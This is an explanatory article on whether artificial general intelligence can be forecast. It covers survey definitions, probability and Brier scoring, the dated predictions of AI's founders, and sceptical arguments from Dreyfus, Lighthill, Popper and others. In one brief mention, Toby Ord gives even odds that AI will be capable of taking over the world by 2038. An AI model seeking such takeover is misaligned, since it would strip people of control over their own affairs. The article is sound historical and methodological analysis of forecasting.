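# Whether artificial general intelligence could be forecast, and how predictions of its arrival have changed

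## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess, but an AGI would handle the whole range, from drafting a contract to designing an experiment. Researchers have been predicting AGI's arrival since the 1950s and still disagree about whether anyone can forecast it.

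Those who think AGI can't be forecast say there is no theory to base a forecast on. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Ways to think about AGI* that nobody has a coherent model of what general intelligence is, or knows why large language models (the systems behind chatbots) work as well as they do, so nobody can measure how far they have left to go. Others still publish dates. Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away in October 2026.

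In a July 2026 interview for Robert Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord called "We don't know" the best single summary of when AI will happen. He also gave even odds that by 2038 AI will be capable of taking over the world and will have at least doubled the speed of science. The two answers are compatible because someone can make a forecast without claiming to know the date.

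### Which event

"Nearly all cognitive work" is too vague a standard for judging whether a forecast was right. Forecasters therefore choose their own tests, and the dates they give depend a good deal on which test they choose.

The best-known test used in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and told them that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" includes manual work, such as wiring a house.

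The same survey also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That description doesn't match the survey's wording, which repeats the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

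Occupations are bundles of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. If the two terms name the same event, the gap comes from how the questions were framed. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, including the job that the respondent expected machines to take last.

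A more recent test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists and other specialists along with superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has these parts:

- The system is commercially available.
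- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

Suppose a company sells a system that does desk work better than nearly all lawyers and accountants, but costs three times their wages and cannot repair a tap. This system is AGI under the LEAP test but fails the HLMI test, because it is too expensive and cannot do the physical work. If a laboratory instead has a machine that does every task cheaply but does not release it, HLMI is feasible even though nothing on the market meets the LEAP test.

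A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines AGI by four conditions. The careers organization 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that these are too strict because they include general robotic abilities, and too lax because they leave out long projects and original scientific ideas. A system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

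Some researchers define AGI by cognitive ability rather than by the work a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and adapts human psychological tests in ten domains to measure it. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Extrapolating from those two scores to 100% is risky because, as Sarma and colleagues note about uneven abilities in general, a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the last 20% contains.

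The philosopher Shannon Vallor considers general intelligence an outdated scientific concept like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, grants much of this but compares AGI to the word processor. "Processing words" is no single scientific capacity either, but everyone knows what a word processor is and how it changed secretarial work. AGI can likewise mean a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them. That reply seems sufficient for forecasting, because a forecast needs an event that observers can recognize, whether or not the event corresponds to anything fundamental about minds.

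Even recognizing AGI is hard, and no generally accepted test for it exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties essential to others. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from the valley but much harder to place once hikers are in the mist.

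LEAP avoids this problem by asking when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives the forecast a definite outcome, but also makes it partly a forecast of what the panelists will think.

Forecasts may also refer to different stages of the technology. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside one company, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

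### One forecast, several dates

A careful forecaster does not give a year. She spreads 100% of probability over all the years in which the event might happen, and keeps some back for "never". Here is an invented example:

| AGI first arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 13% | 21% |
| 2029 | 11% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 6% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
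| 2033–2040 | 24% | 74% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 88% |
| after 2060, or never | 12% | 100% |

The most likely year, the mode, is 2028. The median is 2032, because the running total reaches 50% at the end of that year. The forecaster can therefore truthfully say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that there is a 79% chance AGI won't have arrived by the end of it. A newspaper that printed only the first statement would quote her accurately but mislead its readers. The mode comes early because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades.

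Real forecasts have this shape. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord published by Forethought, gives the early-2026 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his distribution had its mode in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median in 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" understates how informative such a forecast is, but still describes it better than "four years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five. The title *AI 2027* caused a similar misunderstanding, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had already moved to 2028 by February 2025, before the scenario was published, according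 to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Many published medians are also conditional. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thinks this is 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they could not be judged right or wrong if a government halted the work.

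### Keeping score

A single event that doesn't happen cannot refute a forecast that gave it a 30% chance, since events with that chance usually don't happen. Judging probabilities takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance happen, and so on.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That 30% is the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and it is a sensible place to start. A skilled forecaster goes above it on days when rain is more likely and below it on days when rain is less likely.

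The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both virtues. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Say a forecaster gives three AI milestones chances of 90%, 70% and 20% of arriving within the year, and only the first arrives:

- 90%, happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
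- 70%, did not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- 20%, did not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Her average score is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to every question. Most of her penalty comes from the forecast that was confident and wrong. Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%.

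### Why AGI resists scoring

AGI is a single event, and on the stricter tests it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are therefore no resolved AGI forecasts from which to work out anyone's calibration. There is also no obvious base rate. Counting past announcements that thinking machines were near gives a rate of roughly zero, while counting long-sought technologies that arrived once enough money went into them gives a much higher one. The history doesn't establish which comparison is right. Evans, though a sceptic, warns that leading scientists' past errors are a reason to hesitate, not proof that they are wrong now.

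The early part of a forecast can be scored sooner, however. The invented distribution above gives a 21% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. If that year ends without AGI, the forecaster scores 0.21², or about 0.04, on that question. Someone who had said 1% scores 0.0001, and someone who had said 90% scores 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Waiting therefore exposes overconfident early dates, but it is much less useful for judging between 21% and 1%, since both forecasters expected a "no". Further questions about 2029 and 2030 add little, because they concern the same event and are not independent trials. A sceptic who keeps giving low probabilities will score better than the others each year until AGI arrives, and then much worse.

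For this reason, people check AGI forecasters on shorter-term predictions, such as how models will score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Epoch AI compared a survey's predictions with results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

That evidence is indirect. One concern is that the best forecasters, as 80,000 Hours notes, earned their reputations on near-term current events, and their skill may not carry over to something distant and unprecedented. AI researchers know the technology, but most have no forecasting record. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should weigh more.

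The other part would remain even with perfect forecasters. Someone may predict exactly how long a task AI systems will be able to complete in 2028 and still misdate AGI, because, as Ord told Wiblin, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. Failure on near-term questions is probably stronger evidence about an AGI forecast than success. If a forecaster derives her AGI date from the growth of computing power and gets that growth badly wrong, she no longer has a basis for the date, but even if she gets it right, the step from computing power to AGI is as uncertain as before.

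### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about AGI forecasting often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone can know the date, whether anyone can give a useful probability, and whether past forecasts were any good.

A forecaster can give a good probability for an event without knowing when it will happen. A physicist cannot say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but can state very precisely the chance that it decays within the hour. AGI forecasters have no half-life to look up, so their probabilities need some other support, and Evans doubts that they have any. He argues that averaging many experts' guesses gives an accurate average of their uncertainty but no knowledge of what they are forecasting. Ord answers that a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can draw up an evacuation plan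 without knowing the date of the eruption. Such a probability is useful if it is better founded than a guess and if some decision would change with it. A distribution so wide that no outcome would count against it may meet neither condition.

How good past forecasts were is a separate, historical question. Evans quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist within three to eight years. No such machine appeared, which counts against the forecast but does not show whether a more careful person, with the evidence available in 1970, could have given sensible odds.

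## 1950 to 1973: dates given by the founders of AI

Sceptics still cite Minsky's forecast and a few others from AI's first two decades against anyone who puts a date on AGI. They mostly rely on second-hand accounts, and several of the original forecasts are narrower or more hedged than those accounts suggest. The forecasters also did not all reason in the same way.

### What they predicted, and why

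The mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest prediction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. In the form that later researchers adopted, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, so the machine would have to fool people fairly often but could still be distinguishable from a person.

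Turing based the date on an estimate of the work involved. He thought the game needed a store of about 10⁹ binary digits, which engineers could build, and that the hard part would be filling it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), provided they threw nothing away. He hoped for a quicker method, such as programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". In an introduction to the paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who thought Turing had meant the paper more as propaganda than as philosophy.

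Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were bolder. In November 1957 Simon read their joint talk to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, later printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
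- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Simon added that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems that people had applied their minds to. Only this last prediction concerns anything like AGI, and he gave no date for it.

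Simon and Newell argued from recent programs and how quickly new ones were appearing. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) describe a program that had learned to tell two printed characters apart, one that designed small electric motors and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Their own Logic Theorist found proofs in formal logic. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", but treated them as early successes that would lead to the rest.

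I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

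By Good's figures, the brain's cortex has about five billion neurons working at once, whereas computers were much faster but did far less in parallel. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment and be fluent in ordinary language. This description fits the large language models of the 2020s fairly well, but he could not work out from it when such a machine would arrive.

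Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also found a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 11 years his central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, although the target had also become more demanding. Unlike Simon and Minsky, Good did attach a margin of error.

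Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so its deadline was 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, since the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. The passage makes sense if Simon meant that machines could do any job but that employing a person would still be more economical for many of them. The survey term HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than people, so on that reading his forecast was weaker than a forecast of HLMI, though still ambitious.

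Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Like Simon, he pointed to machines that played games, learned to play them, and dealt with abstract mathematics and some ordinary language, and he called these the beginnings.

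The 1970 quotation that Evans uses, which gives three to eight years, is much less reliable and shouldn't count for or against Minsky. It comes from an article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky denied the words as soon as he saw them in print, and later said they were made up. Darrach was careless. He misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and described a machine able to roam the moon for months when, according to a historian Muehlhauser cites, it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had thought at the time that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away, but this is hardly better evidence, because Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981.

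### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Simon and Minsky both assumed that a program that could do a small part of what people do was a small part of the way to human-level intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that assumption in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. He reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that nearly all of these fields had succeeded quickly at first and then stalled.

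In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw then wrote a more elaborate program, which prompted Simon to repeat his optimism in print. In October 1960 that program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Machine translation also stalled after early progress. Researchers soon built a mechanical dictionary, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million, but nobody could get a computer to choose the right word from its context. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were still not proving such theorems when the three years were up.

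Dreyfus objected to defining progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. He wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Each branch brings the climber closer to the moon, but climbing will never get him there. Critics later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name that Dreyfus credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had made the same complaint about machine translation, where researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the easy ones.

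The objection undermines forecasts based on the pace of early successes. If those successes come from the easy part of a problem, a forecaster can't use their pace to predict progress on the rest. This doesn't show that the rest will take long or that the goal is out of reach, and Dreyfus claimed more than the objection supports. He held that people notice what matters without checking every possibility, tolerate ambiguity and separate the essential from the incidental, and that machines able to do the same could not be digital computers.

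Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert was right about this. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged neural networks, which run on digital computers, to be better than people in three of Dreyfus's four areas. The exception was problem solving, where AI has since closed much of the gap in mathematics. The networks succeed largely through pattern recognition, which Dreyfus had identified as the ability underlying the others. He was right that the programs of 1965 lacked this ability, but wrong about whether a computer could have it.

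### How a search tree grows

Another reason success on small problems can mislead is that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A chess program that looks ahead must consider each possible move, then each reply to it, and so on. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* turns ahead means examining about 35ᵈ positions. The times below assume a computer that checks a million positions a second, which is faster than computers of the period.

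| Turns ahead, counting both players | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Making the computer ten times faster lets the program look only about two-thirds of a turn further ahead, though someone who watched it go from two turns to four might expect it to reach ten soon. On a smaller board, or in checkers, where captures are compulsory and there are fewer choices, the number of positions grows more slowly, so the same program appears much more capable.

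The applied mathematician James Lighthill made this growth, the combinatorial explosion, one of his main complaints in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. The council published it in 1973 in the *Lighthill Report*, together with comments from researchers. Lighthill argued that general methods soon took too long to run and worked only when programmers added detailed knowledge of each problem. According to the *Lighthill report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, he judged chess programs no better than human amateurs and found robots meant to combine hand-eye coordination with common sense entirely disappointing.

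Lighthill presented his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described was real, but it was less of a barrier than it seemed, because game-playing programs can skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. With ideal ordering of the moves, this pruning reduces the number of positions to examine to roughly its square root, so a program can search twice as deep with the same effort. IBM's Deep Blue combined pruning with special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second.

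Lighthill himself expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, computer studies of the brain would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would give up the general-purpose work in between. That work was still going on in 1998, a year after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

### The score

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: imitation game | about 2000 | 2014 on a lenient reading, 2025 on a strict one |
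| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1967 | no agreed date, perhaps the 1990s |
| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | 1967 | has not happened |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1980 | has not happened |
| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1990s | not by then, arguably in the 2020s |
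| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | has not happened |

The chess prediction has the clearest outcome. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, forty years after Simon and Newell predicted a computer champion within ten. The earliest plausible candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which William McCune's program EQP proved in 1996. However, a person had posed the conjecture, so the program proved the theorem but did not discover it, and mathematicians could argue about its importance. AI has since settled famous problems whose importance they could not dispute. Whether the music prediction has come true depends on which critics one asks. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but fooling an audience with an imitation is not quite what Simon and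 Newell described. Computer models became an important tool in psychology, but most theories in the field still do not take that form.

A machine could be said to have first passed Turing's test in either 2014 or 2025. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, just above Turing's threshold of 30%. A much better experiment came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. Turing's threshold was evidently not very high, since ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled people 23% of the time in the same experiment.

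As Turing expected, ordinary desktop computers had a billion binary digits of memory by about 2000, but nobody knew how to program them to pass his test. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators in the same experiment took for the human 56% of the time, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing estimated, though a smaller program might also pass.

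The predicted feats that can be dated came 14 to 30 years late, and the broadest predictions have not yet been fulfilled. Good's prediction holds up better than the others because he called it "more probable than not", and one miss cannot refute a probability. Simon did not hedge his claims, so a miss does refute them.

Even a correct forecast of when computers would play great chess would have been little help in forecasting AGI, because Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, reported that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a program that played great chess would take them to the core of human intellect.

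### The field, or its most quotable members

The predictions of five or six men are a small, nonrandom sample. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date, so the surviving predictions probably overstate how optimistic their colleagues were.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John Pierce of Bell Labs were among the doubters. Shannon had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion John McCarthy, who had helped to organize the workshop, told Pierce that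 his picture of computers was static and almost completely false. Pierce remained doubtful, and when Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, he asked how long he would have to wait.

The chess prediction also drew ridicule. On the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a reader of the articles about Newell and Simon's program recalls laughing at the forecast because they knew "too much about chess". In a 1972 poll, more computer scientists thought human-level machines were over fifty years away than thought they would arrive within twenty.

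The optimism extended beyond two or three people. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal that Moravec called plausible at the time. Muehlhauser concludes that some of the field's leaders, but not all, thought a couple of decades might be enough, and that they failed to persuade most people outside their circle. He guesses that if he had been there, a few hours with Simon and Minsky might have persuaded him, but a week of serious study would probably have left him closer to Shannon's view. He concedes that hindsight makes this hard to judge. His guess bears on whether a careful person in 1970 could have given sensible odds. The evidence for caution was already in print, and Shannon had used the same kind of evidence to reach a view that holds up well.

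### Fewer dates after 1973

The field lost funding and credibility because of these failures. On the basis of Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and American military funding fell at about the same time. Researchers also became careful about what they said. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said it would take between five and 500 years, a range too wide to be proved wrong or to plan by.

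Funding returned in the early 1980s and went mostly to expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers were still nervous, and at a 1984 panel Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran ahead of results again. Of the published forecasts Muehlhauser examined, only three from 1971 to 1992 give a date for anything like HLMI. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men based their forecasts on the growth of computing power rather than the achievements of AI programs.

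## The argument that AGI could not be forecast

McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years sounds like a joke, but he had a serious reason for it. He thought AI still lacked some basic ideas, and nobody can schedule the arrival of an idea. Other people made versions of this argument from the 1950s to the 2020s. In its strongest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To date an invention, a forecaster needs a theory of what the invention requires, a model that measures how much of it is still missing, and a known path to the rest.
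2. For AGI, nobody had the theory, the model or the path.
3. Therefore nobody could say when AGI would arrive.

Evans illustrates the first premise with the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon in 1969. Its engineers had a theory of gravity and understood why their rockets flew. They knew how far away the Moon was and could calculate what would happen if they made an engine 25% bigger. Evans thinks that Isaac Newton, given the specifications of the Saturn rocket, could in principle have worked out whether it would reach the Moon. Researchers who build larger language models cannot do this kind of calculation.

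### What was missing

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories of where history is heading, such as Marxism. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history either. Someone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later imagined a man in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. To explain what a wheel is, the man has to describe its rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so he invents it.

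It is hard to describe a wheel without explaining how to make one, but anyone can describe AGI by what it would do. The survey definition of HLMI, for example, mentions no mechanism. Popper's reasoning rules out forecasting AGI by listing the missing ideas and adding up the years each will take, but it doesn't obviously rule out using other evidence to estimate how likely it is that someone will have had those ideas by 2040. Popper himself was stricter, exempting economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions but not predictions of developments that, like AGI, depend on new knowledge.

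McCarthy applied the point to AI on a question-and-answer page that he last revised in 2007. He wrote that a few people expected human-level AI to come from writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. Most researchers, he said, believed it needed fundamental new ideas, and so nobody could predict when it would come.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that the laws of physics allow a brain to do. He thought the idea programmers were missing was an account of how people create new explanations. He considered this a problem for philosophy and thought that, until someone solved it, nobody could even begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do. He concluded that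 the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

That verdict is hard to test. In Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If so, no improvement in existing programs, however large, can count as evidence that AGI is closer, and the view cannot be refuted until someone builds an AGI.

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman machine intelligence to transform civilization by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster computers are not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. In their view, programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something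 equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, they thought, would take a massive acceleration of science. They expected science to slow down instead, because researchers find more to explain as they learn more about the brain, an effect they called the complexity brake.

Developers built the systems that have since come closest to AGI from scratch, by training large networks on text and other data. They did this without the scientific understanding of human thought that Allen and Greaves had considered a prerequisite. This is evidence against the claim that building AGI requires a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't weaken the claim that predicting when AGI will arrive requires one. It may even support that claim, since few people in 2011 foresaw how well such training would work.

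The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more interested in how people misjudge how far away AGI is. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he asked readers to imagine handing Newton an iPhone. Newton could watch it play films and music, but he could not tell what it was unable to do. He might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. He could check the Saturn rocket because he knew the relevant physics, but he didn't know the physics behind the phone. Brooks thought that people who talk about AGI are in the same position. They don't know its limits, so they can credit it with any ability and nobody can prove them wrong.

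Brooks also warned against judging a machine's ability as if it were a person's. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee can also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is good to eat. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the same label but could not answer either question. Language models now answer such questions easily, but the warning still applies wherever a model's abilities are uneven. Assuming that a model with a human-level score on one task must be close to human level on others is the same mistake that Dreyfus's man in the tree made.

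Evans accepts that engineering can run ahead of theory, as Galileo's observations came before Newton's laws. In his analogy, people can see the rocket going up without knowing why it works, but they still don't know how far away the Moon is. He says nobody can plot humans and ChatGPT on one chart and extend a line to the point where they meet. Hendrycks and his colleagues later tried something close to this when they scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, but their scores measure the distance to general intelligence only if their ten domains, and the weights they gave them, capture what it requires.

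### Why "unknown" does not mean "far away"

People have drawn three conclusions from the argument, often without noticing that they differ:

- Nobody knows the date of AGI.
- Nobody can justify a probability that AGI will arrive by a given year.
- AGI is far away.

The argument supports the claim that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. It also rules out justified probability estimates, but only if nothing other than a theory can support them. It doesn't support the claim that AGI is far away, because someone with no way to estimate when AGI will arrive cannot know that it will take a long time.

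Although Deutsch thought the field had got nowhere, he found it plausible that "just a single idea" stood between programmers and AGI. He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This doesn't show that AGI was near, since people can take a very long time to find a simple idea. Evans also leaves the question open, answering "Maybe, yes!" when he asks whether larger language models will achieve AGI.

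Allen and Greaves were less consistent. They argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, and also that reaching it by then would take breakthroughs nobody could foresee. But if nobody can foresee the breakthroughs, nobody can be very confident that they won't happen within 34 years. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt Kurzweil's date than to expect a later one.

Brooks's evidence has a similar limit. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes his response to a claim that robots would soon take over most of the jobs in one line of physical work. He pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs and that there had been no realistic demonstrations. That is a good reason to doubt that robots will soon fill a whole occupation, because employers take years to adopt a machine even after it works. But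 it is a poor guide to when someone will first make the machine work, since there were also no working powered airplanes in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew one.

Brooks did not object to dated predictions in principle. He published his own on January 1, 2018 (Brooks, 2018), and was still posting scorecards for them in January 2026.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that feeling that a technology is very far off is almost no evidence of when it will arrive. Among other cases, he cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

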